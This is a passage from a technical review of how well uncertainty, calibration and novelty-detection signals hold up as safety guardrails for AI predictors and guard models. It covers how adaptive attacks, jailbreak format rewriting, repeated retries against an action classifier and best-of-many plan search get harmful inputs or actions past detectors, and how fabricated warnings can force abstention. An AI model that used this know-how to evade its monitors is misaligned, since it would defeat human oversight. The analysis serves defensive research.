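The guardrail works only if $Q$ is close enough to $P_n$ on questions about harm. Bengio and colleagues define a failure of "epistemic caution" as an answer that is much more confident than the posterior. For a tolerance $\rho$, the predictor fails on a query if its estimate is within $\rho/2$ of 0 or 1 while the posterior probability is more than $\rho$ away from that same value. At $\rho=0.1$, a harm estimate of 0.04 is a failure if the posterior probability is 0.11.

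They prove that the share of such failures among the queries the system receives approaches zero as training computation increases. But the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all of these queries, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. With finite training, the predictor may still be overconfident on rare queries, which they compare to an established scientific theory failing under conditions nobody had tested. Novel inputs are often rare queries of this kind, so the predictor may fail on many of them even if its overall failure rate is small.

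### What the safety theorem covers

The main theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The theorem states that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor})\le C\times R$$

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C$ is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, a chatbot can cause severe harm only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 0.01, the probability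 of all 10,000 errors would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

They present this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A single wrong rule, such as "tool calls are safe", can produce thousands of errors at once, so the real probability could be vastly higher. They argue that $C$ is small because training does not directly favour dangerous predictors. Neither quantity can be calculated in practice. Testers could disprove a claim that $R$ is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove it.

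The argument also holds only if the guardrail is adequate when the predictor matches the posterior exactly. Even then, many individually acceptable answers can together create an unacceptable risk. If 1,000 answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, the probability of harm rises from 0.0001 to 0.69. Bengio and colleagues suggest sharing a risk budget among the answers but leave the details to future work.

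The argument is meant to rule out a predictor with hidden goals. It does not cover misuse, adversarial queries, or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. LawZero calls it a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

The theorem also defines safety relative to the posterior $P_n$, which is both the training target and the measure of harm. It does not show that the data contain enough information for $P_n$ to reflect a hazard. Suppose $P_n$ gives the cloud-tool actions a 0.1 probability of harm, although 60% of them do harm. A predictor that outputs 0.1 matches its target exactly, and the theorem's measure of harm contains the same error.

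## How the signals hold up as inputs drift from the training data

A guarantee relative to the training data becomes less useful as inputs grow less like that data. Researchers have measured how the signals behave during this drift, mostly with images, because they can alter an image gradually without changing its correct label.

### Calibration under graded corruption

The first large comparison was *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019). It covered ordinary networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several Bayesian approximations. The researchers distorted test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They also trained a model to predict clicks on advertisements, then replaced a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values to roughly imitate codes appearing and disappearing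 over time. The table shows the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error across the altered test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Ads: median | Ads: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
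| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Every method got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well under slight distortion but lost much of its benefit under heavier distortion. Ensembles held up best on images, and five members gave most of the gain. A single network with twice as many filters did not match them.

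The advertising model is more like an action predictor than an image classifier is, because it has two labels and mostly categorical inputs. For this model, the ensemble was no better calibrated than a single network, although its probabilities had the lowest squared error at most levels of shift. Temperature scaling made calibration worse.

Even the best method could be badly overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unseen classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

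Later studies tested more realistic changes. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks where the hospital scanner, the location or the population changed between training and testing. Ensembles were again among the most effective methods, and models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. For single models, adding a few unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data worked best. Improvements under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data. Adding the texture pictures made this trade-off worse for ensembles, and calibrating each member before averaging worked better.

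*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that corrections applied after training, such as temperature scaling, can make a model's calibration worse when inputs are severely corrupted. They also increased calibration error on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set with the same classes as the original.

The uncertainty signals respond to corruption, but too weakly. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), the strongest distortion of CIFAR-10 raised the error rate of a network with Monte Carlo dropout from 6% to 42%. The entropy of its predictions and the disagreement between its forward passes both roughly quadrupled, but its calibration error still grew from 0.021 to 0.251.

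In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for ensembles. They took 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features, and trained small classifiers on those features to label satellite and aerial images. When they simulated cloud and other disturbances, neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the loss of calibration. A Gaussian process roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. The encoders stayed frozen, so the members of an ensemble could differ only in the small classifier.

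In the same study, the features of encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images changed less under corruption than those of encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, but they lost just as much information about the correct label. A distance-based score computed from such features would change little while the predictions got much worse.

### Rankings that depend on the test

Calibration concerns average confidence, so it doesn't measure how well a novelty detector ranks inputs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared 40 detection methods on four image collections and found that none was consistently best. For novel classes that resemble the familiar ones, nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 0.906 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.711 on ImageNet. Maximum softmax probability scored 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and 0.760 on ImageNet. ASH, which removes many of a network's activations before computing the logits,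 was the worst of the three on CIFAR-10 at 0.753 but the best on ImageNet at 0.782. It also lost much of its performance when the ImageNet network was replaced with a transformer.

The researchers then added distorted, restyled and newly collected pictures of familiar classes to the familiar test set. The AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, and that of maximum softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608, because the detectors tended to flag these pictures as novel. But the classifier was only 54% accurate on the enlarged familiar set, compared with 76% on the original images, so many of the flags that the benchmark counts as mistakes would have stopped wrong predictions.

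Smaller changes can escape detection. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports that scores computed from a trained classifier were close to chance at detecting slight changes to ImageNet pictures. Several distance-based scores did much better on paintings and other artistic versions of the same objects.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that a benchmark should count the classifier's errors, whatever caused them. They accept the most trusted predictions first, record the error rate among the accepted ones, and average that rate over all possible thresholds. These are their results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, where lower is better:

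| Signal | Familiar images | New subtypes of known classes | Distorted images | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.4% | 7.0% | 6.9% | 23.8% |
| Maximum logit | 2.4% | 8.6% | 7.9% | 22.6% |
| Mutual information (Monte Carlo dropout) | 1.4% | 7.6% | 9.3% | 24.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1% | 15.8% | 8.3% | 21.9% |

Mahalanobis distance was best for new classes but allowed more than twice the error rate of softmax probability for new subtypes. The subtype results are probably the most relevant to a guard model, which will receive new types of fraud. Across all datasets, no method beat the softmax baselines over the full range of failures. Mutual information had no particular advantage on new classes, where epistemic uncertainty should be high. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that their results do not support a clear distinction between measures of aleatoric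 and epistemic uncertainty.

They also found a flaw that had made the softmax baseline look worse in earlier comparisons. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, so the most confident predictions can't be ranked against each other. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for detecting a CIFAR-10 transformer's errors from 0.86 to 0.95. Developers of a two-label guard can avoid the problem by ranking inputs by the gap between the two logits.

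*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax probability, and that good results on novelty detection or calibration did not reliably indicate good error detection. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) mixed familiar images with images from new classes and rejected the least trusted predictions first. For most scores, including softmax probability, rejecting more predictions did not steadily reduce the error rate among those kept.

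More recent work confirms that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the data. *TASTE* (2026) found that no method was consistently best across new classes, distortions and geometric changes. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) found that a different method gave the highest epistemic uncertainty on each of three shifted tabular datasets: a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, and an ensemble that uses less compute and whose members share most of their weights.

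*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors on models that match images with text, using 17 familiar datasets. Every detector had an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one dataset. In 7 of 13 comparisons, changing only the underlying model changed which detector was best.

They attribute many of the reversals to two properties of the logits, the best label's absolute fit and its lead over the other labels. Softmax probability measures only the lead. The lead separates familiar from novel images well on ImageNet, but on a collection of bird species the absolute fit does. On the bird images, the FPR@95 was 2% for the maximum logit and 23% for a softmax score. Their remedy converts a detector's score and measures of both properties into percentiles among familiar inputs, then uses the lowest percentile. This cut the average FPR@95 of the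 softmax score from 42.6% to 30.5%, so nearly a third of the novel images still passed as familiar.

### Why a threshold does not transfer

A detector can keep ranking inputs correctly while its threshold becomes useless. Suppose the novelty scores of familiar messages follow $N(0,1)$ and the developer allows 1% false alarms, which puts the threshold at 2.33. Then a harmless change, such as a new message format, adds a constant $\delta$ to every score. The false positive rate becomes

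$$\text{FPR}(\delta)=1-\Phi(2.33-\delta)$$

Out of 10,000 harmless messages, the system flags about 100 (1%) before the change, 920 (9%) after a shift of one standard deviation, and 3,700 (37%) after a shift of two. If the change also raises the scores of novel messages by the same amount, the AUROC stays exactly the same, so a benchmark that reports only AUROC cannot reveal the problem.

A shift in the other direction reduces false alarms but lets more novel inputs through. In the study by Lehmann and colleagues, simulated clouds had a comparable effect on a confidence threshold. At the highest severity, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the classifiers remained so confident that nearly every image still passed the threshold.

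Jaeger and colleagues used held-out CIFAR-100 images to set thresholds for keeping the error rate among accepted predictions below 15%, using a method that gives a statistical guarantee. The error rate stayed below 15% on new images from the same source but began to exceed that limit when the researchers distorted the images.

The developer could reset the threshold every day to flag the top 1% of recent scores. This keeps the share of flagged inputs constant, but it treats the other 99% as familiar, however new they are. If 5% of the day's messages belong to a new kind of fraud, a threshold that flags 1% of all messages can catch at most a fifth of that fraud.

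### Estimating the error rate of a whole batch

Sometimes a developer only needs to know how often the predictor is wrong on this week's inputs, for instance to decide whether to retrain it. Kalita and Singh note that agreement between models, or their average confidence, can predict accuracy on unlabeled shifted data.

With two guards and two labels, the arithmetic is simple. The guards disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. If $D$ is the share of inputs on which they disagree and $s$ the share that both get wrong, their average error rate is

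$$e=\frac D2+s$$

The developer can observe $D$ without labels but has to assume something about $s$. Suppose that on labelled familiar messages each guard is wrong 10% of the time and half of each guard's errors are shared, so $s$ is 5% and $D$ is 10%. On 1,000 drifted messages, the guards disagree 200 times. If half of each guard's errors are still shared, each guard is wrong on 200 of these messages, or 20%.

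This estimate can be exactly right without identifying which messages are mislabeled. Each guard mislabels 100 messages that the other labels correctly, and both give the same wrong label to another 100. A system that abstains whenever the guards disagree therefore accepts 800 messages, of which 100, or 12.5%, have the wrong label. Before the drift, 5.6% of accepted messages had the wrong label.

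Average confidence has the same limitation. A predictor that is right 70% of the time and gives every input a confidence of 0.7 has an average confidence equal to its accuracy, but its confidence cannot distinguish errors from correct predictions. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out across a batch, but a decision about one input depends on how accurate the confidence estimate is for that input.

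The assumption about shared errors can also fail for a whole batch. If every guard passes the lie about a failed tool call, a batch of such conversations produces no disagreement, and the estimated error rate is zero. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten estimation methods. Many ranked performance well on synthetic distortions, with a rank correlation above 0.7, but did less well on more complex real-world shifts. A high rank correlation shows only that a method gets the order right, so its estimated error rates can still be far off.

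### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. Suppose a developer has the novelty scores of $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in training. To limit false alarms to a rate $\beta$, the developer sorts the scores and uses the $m$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where

$$m=\lceil(n+1)(1-\beta)\rceil\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad P(\text{new score}>\hat q)\le\beta$$

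With 999 scores and $\beta=0.01$, the threshold is the 990th smallest. If every order of these scores and the new one is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 1%. Kalita and Singh used this argument to certify that six mild alterations would not change an image's label, and their limit on wrong certificates held in all 84 runs.

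Scores are exchangeable when every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but old and drifted inputs generally are not. If the new inputs tend to score higher, their ranks are no longer uniform, and the threshold may be too low. In the Gaussian example, a conformal threshold would also be close to 2.33, so the shift of one standard deviation would again raise the false alarm rate to about 9%.

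A developer can apply the same method to the harm estimate. The score of a labelled case is then 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. For a new input, the system keeps every label whose score is within the threshold, and it abstains unless exactly one remains. With $\beta=0.1$, the retained labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time. This rate is an average over all inputs, so a system could reach it with 92% on the common kinds of message and 52% on a rare kind that makes up 5% of the total. When applied to novelty scores, the method limits false alarms on familiar inputs but does not guarantee how many novel inputs it catches.

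Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a known covariate shift by weighting each calibration case by $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$, the density of the inputs now arriving divided by that of the calibration inputs. Suppose 90% of the calibration messages are in English and 10% in Swahili, and the threshold excludes the correct label for 5% of the English messages and 55% of the Swahili ones. The overall error rate is 10%, as intended. If Swahili grows to half of all messages, the error rate rises to 30%. With each Swahili case weighted nine times as heavily as an English one, the calibration data also give an error rate of 30%, and the method raises the threshold until the rate is back at 10%.

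To do this, the developer must know the density ratio or estimate it from a sample of the new inputs. The shift must also be purely covariate, because the weights adjust only how common each kind of input is. If the mix of languages changes gradually, recent unlabelled messages may be enough to estimate the ratio. The first message of a new kind is harder to handle, because the calibration data contain no similar messages to reweight. With the true ratio, such a message would have infinite weight, and the method would keep both labels and abstain. But to assign that weight, the developer would already have to know that the message is novel.

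## Inputs chosen to look familiar

Novel inputs can arise for reasons unrelated to the predictor's novelty detector, such as a switch to a new language or file format. They are harder to detect when a person or a search process picks them because they get past the detector. A detector that catches 99% of novel inputs on average can then fail nearly every time, because most of the inputs picked are from the 1% it misses.

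### Attackers and optimising agents

Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes attackers by what they know. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector and targets only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has both models and looks for an input that fools both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the detector works but not its parameters, and can practise on a similar model, because inputs that fool one network often fool another.

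Selection can happen without an attacker. A planner that picks the option with the lowest harm estimate also favours options whose harm is underestimated, even if its only goal is to finish its task.

### Attacks that ignore the detector

Kalita and Singh attacked 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing each pixel by at most 2, 4 or 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They did not design the attack to evade any detector. They then measured how well several scores separated attacked images from clean ones. Their consistency score measures how stable a prediction is under six mild changes.

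| Score (AUROC) | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of the last hidden layer's features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Softmax confidence did far worse than chance at detecting attacked images because the attack makes the classifier very confident in a wrong label. At the highest attack strength, an attacked image nearly always looked more familiar than a clean one. A defender could flag unusually high confidence, but an attacker who knew this could stop the attack once the confidence looked ordinary.

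### Attacks that include the detector

Kalita and Singh also tested an adaptive attack on four of the models. Besides pushing the image towards a wrong label, it rewarded predictions that stayed stable under the six mild changes. A weight set the importance of stability:

| Weight on stability | Attacks that succeed at 4/255 | Consistency AUROC at 4/255 | Attacks that succeed at 8/255 | Consistency AUROC at 8/255 |
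|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 9% | 0.05 |

At a weight of 5, detection collapsed, but the classifier still labeled over 90% of the attacked images correctly, so there was little harm to detect. The middle row is worse for a defender. At 8/255, 86% of the attacks worked, and the score separated attacked images from clean ones only weakly. The score still helped find the classifier's errors among the attacked images, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 at every weight. Kalita and Singh tried only this one adaptive objective and do not claim adversarial robustness.

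Earlier detectors did worse. Carlini and Wagner examined ten from seven papers and defeated each with a tailored attack. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector, a network trained to recognise attacked images of handwritten digits, caught 98% of attacks not designed to evade it. Attacks designed to evade it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10% larger.

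A failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better attack may exist. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, broke two published defences that had been trained to resist attacks. When they retrained one of these, ATOM, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it, its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers as novel fell from 0.944 to 0.241.

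A defence also has to resist two kinds of attack, those that make a novel input look familiar and those that make a familiar one look novel. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) point out in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that some detectors become more resistant to one kind but less resistant to the other. Their method adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and uses the median and spread of the copies' novelty scores. With little noise, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.91 without an attack and 0.19 under an attack of strength 8/255 that made novel images look familiar. With more noise, the AUROC fell to 0.85 without an attack but rose to 0.54 under attack, which is still barely better than chance.

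A defender who can wait may do better by testing inputs in batches. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares recent queries with a clean reference set and limits the rate of false alarms. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the test detected nearly all attacked batches of ten images. It also remained effective against an adaptive attack. But attacked images made up at least 20% of each attacked batch, so the results don't cover an attacker who hides one harmful message among thousands of ordinary ones.

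### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it is to reject a suspicious input than to label it correctly. A classifier with a reject option is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an input if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within $\epsilon$. Anyone with such a classifier can build one that never rejects and correctly labels every version within $\epsilon/2$.

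Suppose a guard with a reject option is robust to changes of up to four words in a certain message, and a version with two changed words arrives. If the guard accepts it, the new classifier uses the guard's label. If the guard rejects it, the new classifier searches all messages within two words of it until it finds one that the guard accepts. The search cannot come up empty, because the original message is among the candidates. Any message $x'$ that it finds is at most four words from the original $x$, since for the received version $\hat x$

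$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac\epsilon2+\frac\epsilon2=\epsilon$$

The guard accepted $x'$, so by assumption its label is correct. But the search takes a lot of computation, because a 50-word message and a vocabulary of 50,000 words give about three trillion candidates with two changed words.

The construction is too slow to use as a classifier, but it can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr calculated how robust a classifier the published results of 14 detectors would each imply. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far more robust than any that researchers had built. For example, the results that Lee and colleagues reported for their Mahalanobis detector at 20/255 imply a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, where the best actual classifier had 59%. These gaps probably arose because most of the detectors were never tested against a strong adaptive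 attack. The construction's unlimited computation could conceivably explain them instead, but Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a shortage of data, and the construction uses no extra data.

Conversely, a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust at $\epsilon$. A reject option therefore at most doubles the distance a system can withstand, if computation is ignored. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

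The theorem concerns altered versions of inputs that the system already handles correctly, such as a known kind of fraud that an attacker disguises by changing a few words. A developer who finds it hard to train a guard to classify these disguised inputs correctly should not expect a detector for them to be much easier to build. The theorem doesn't limit the detection of a new kind of fraud that resembles nothing in the training data.

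Developers can make the classifier itself more robust by training it on attacked examples with their correct labels, but this may not improve abstention. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) notes that such training doesn't explicitly preserve the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, so accuracy under attack can rise while that ranking gets worse.

### The best of many plans

An agent that searches through plans can exploit a predictor's errors without altering any input. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for language-model judges that choose the best of $K$ responses, and the same mathematics applies to an agent that chooses the plan with the lowest predicted harm. Let $e_k$ be the amount by which the predictor underestimates the harm of plan $k$. Suppose these errors average zero and have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$. For any $t>0$,

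$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb E[\max_k e_k]}\le\mathbb E\big[e^{\,t\max_k e_k}\big]\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb E\big[e^{\,te_k}\big]\le K\,e^{\,t^2v/2}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\mathbb E[\max_k e_k]\le\frac{\ln K}{t}+\frac{tv}{2}$. The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln K/v}$, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_k e_k\big]\le\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

The chosen plan's error cannot exceed the largest error, so the bound covers it too. For 10,000 plans, the bound is 4.3 standard deviations.

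Suppose the predictor estimates log-odds of harm with independent Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and every available plan has a true harm probability of 0.2. The plan with the lowest estimate is then simply the one with the largest error:

| Plans compared | Bound on the error | Average error of the chosen plan | Typical harm estimate for the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
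| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.005 |

A threshold of 0.01 would block more than 999 in 1,000 of these plans if the agent proposed them at random. But if the agent proposed the best-scoring of 10,000, the threshold would usually let it through, even though that plan is just as dangerous as the others.

The search also tends to find safer plans when plans differ in their true risk. If the true log-odds vary across plans as much as the errors do, on average half of the chosen plan's apparent advantage is real. With 10,000 plans centred on a risk of 0.2, the chosen plan typically has an estimated risk of 0.001 and a true risk of 0.016. It is much safer than the average plan but about 15 times as risky as predicted.

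The bound grows slowly with the number of plans, reaching 6.1 standard deviations for 100 million. But it assumes thin tails, and a predictor that has learned a wrong rule can violate that assumption. Suppose one plan in 1,000 falls into a blind spot where the predictor always returns its lowest possible estimate. The chance that at least one plan falls into the blind spot is about 1% among ten plans and over 99.99% among 10,000. If any plan does, the agent will choose such a plan.

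Averaging several predictors reduces $v$ but leaves any error they share. A novelty detector removes some bad plans, but the agent then chooses from those that passed, including novel plans that the detector misclassified as familiar. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to a search that adjusts its proposals in response to earlier scores, if the errors still average zero and have thin tails given the search's history. An agent that has learned where the predictor is too optimistic breaks this condition.

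Retrying after a refusal is also a form of search. Anthropic roughly estimated the miss rate of Claude Code's action classifier at 17%. If an agent tried ten variants of a dangerous action, and each independently had a 17% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is 84%. Real variants resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower, but a per-action miss rate can still badly understate the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

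### Certified detection

A certificate replaces the search for a stronger attack with a proof that no attack within a stated distance can succeed. Meinke and colleagues combine an ordinary classifier with a small second network that estimates the probability $p(i\mid x)$ that an input $x$ is in-distribution. With $K$ labels, the combined prediction is

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,i)\,p(i\mid x)+\frac1K\big(1-p(i\mid x)\big)$$

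When the second network considers an input novel, all labels get nearly equal probability, whatever the classifier's own output $p(y\mid x,i)$. Since that output is at most 1, the confidence for every altered version $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ satisfies

$$\max_{x'}p(y\mid x')\le\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{x'}p(i\mid x')+\frac1K$$

Calculating the lowest and highest values that each unit of the second network can take gives a bound on the right side. For instance, if two inputs can each change by up to 0.01, a unit that computes $2x_1-3x_2$ can change by at most 0.05. Repeating this calculation layer by layer bounds the network's final output. For a guard with two labels, if $p(i\mid x')$ cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere within the distance, the guard's confidence cannot exceed 0.55.

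The certified distance was 0.01 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 brightness levels. Meinke and colleagues tested a classifier of nine kinds of animal on photographs of aircraft:

| Method | Accuracy on animals | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 97.10% | 0.997 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Certified method | 97.25% | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

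The proof did not reduce accuracy here, and the gap between the last two columns shows that no stronger attack within that distance could do much more damage. Unlike ordinary ReLU networks, the method also makes confidence fall towards $1/K$ far from the training data. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) described an earlier method with comparable guarantees on CIFAR-10, but that method was only about 87% accurate when Meinke and colleagues retrained it, compared with 95% for theirs.

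The guarantees were much weaker elsewhere. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the guaranteed AUROC was between 0.09 and 0.23, far below chance. Even for the animals, Meinke and colleagues could not prove a useful limit on the FPR@95 for altered novel images. The method needs training outliers, and a novel input gets a useful certificate only if the second network recognises it as novel. The method also does not protect against attacks that make familiar inputs look novel.

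Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, certify any existing classifier without retraining it. They average its predictions over many copies of the input with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top label's average probability is $p>1/2$, then for every change whose total Euclidean length is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the averaged confidence stays below

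$$p+\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. At $p=0.6$ and $\sigma=0.25$, the radius is 0.063 and the bound is 0.80. Above about $p=0.67$, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing over the full radius, so it cannot help with a novel input that already gets high confidence. The guarantee covers only the averaged classifier, and in practice it holds only with high probability. Each input also requires many noisy copies.

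Certified methods also give up some performance against actual attacks. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that, with a pixel-change limit of 8/255, these methods could not compete with models trained on attacked examples. The main difficulty in using them for a guard model is that a limit on pixel changes has no direct equivalent for text, where an attacker can rewrite a whole message and keep its meaning.

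### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker who wants disruption can instead make familiar inputs look novel. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. Its threshold limits how often it abstains on normal sensor data, but that guarantee doesn't apply to data an attacker has altered. An attack with access to the sensor channel made the monitor abstain on 96% of queries. The agent took no wrong action, but almost every decision went to human planners.

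Robustness tests may not penalize these false alarms. Tramèr's definition, for example, counts the rejection of any altered input as a success, and *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) observes that studies typically assign such rejections no explicit penalty. If a miss has a loss of 4 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, flagging 96% of 10,000 harmless inputs produces the same total loss as 2,400 misses.

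An attacker can gain little beyond adding to a system's workload by sending it strange inputs of their own. An attacker who can influence other people's inputs, or the information an agent reads while working for them, is more dangerous. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies agents that find fabricated warnings in otherwise normal tasks and stop when they should act. It also examines how instructions to put caution first make this effect stronger.

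Preventing a robot from stopping completely can leave it stalled instead. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) tested phrases that trigger a robot's safety responses. It reports that one defence cut complete stops to 10% of trials for one model, but the robot mostly kept acknowledging the warnings instead of continuing its task. With these stalls included, the attack disrupted 98% of trials, 31.5 percentage points more than in trials without an attack.

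Forced abstention is at least easy to notice. *ConfGuard* recommends treating an abstention rate far above the normal range across all machines as evidence of an attack. But Zhou and colleagues note that harmless changes in the data can also trigger their batch test, and such changes can raise the abstention rate too, so a high rate alone doesn't identify the cause.

The operator of a system can abuse abstention too. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) shows that an institution can train a model to be artificially uncertain about selected groups of people while keeping its accuracy elsewhere, then cite caution as the reason for refusing them service. An auditor can look for groups on which the model's confidence is much lower than its accuracy, because a real lack of knowledge should lower both.

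## Language-model harm classifiers facing new attack formats

People who attack a chatbot usually rewrite a forbidden request in a form that the guard model has not seen. The rewritten prompt, called a jailbreak, is meant to get an answer that the chatbot would normally refuse to give. Attackers rarely calculate small changes to the input instead.

### From label tokens to a harm score

Some guards have a final layer that outputs a probability. Others, such as Meta's Llama Guard, output a verdict in words. To get a probability from one of these, the software gives the guard its instructions and the conversation, then applies the softmax to the logits of only two possible next tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe".

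Rescaling a guard model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" to sum to 1 can hide the fact that both were low, which is a sign of trouble. Suppose that for a garbled message, the model assigns 0.02 to "safe", 0.001 to "unsafe", and the remaining 0.979 to other tokens. After rescaling, it reports "safe" with 95% confidence.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that a guard model's scores can depend on a single word. The first Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5% when the entire prompt was a space, but 18.2% when it was the word "unsafe". They also paired 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts with blank replies, which are harmless in either case. For these replies, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after safe prompts and 16.4% after unsafe ones. Its score depended largely on the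 prompt when it should have depended on the reply, a shortcut that HaloGuard's developers also found.

A new format can remove the wording that a guard relies on while leaving the request understandable to a more capable chatbot. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 100 harmful prompts in three formats. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 72% of the plain versions, 50% of those wrapped in elaborate instructions, 20% of those embedded in program code, and 12% of those that were encoded. The intent was the same each time, so the format caused the drop.

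### Calibration under attack

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 public datasets. The expected calibration error, averaged over datasets, ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for judging prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for judging replies. Several guards made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

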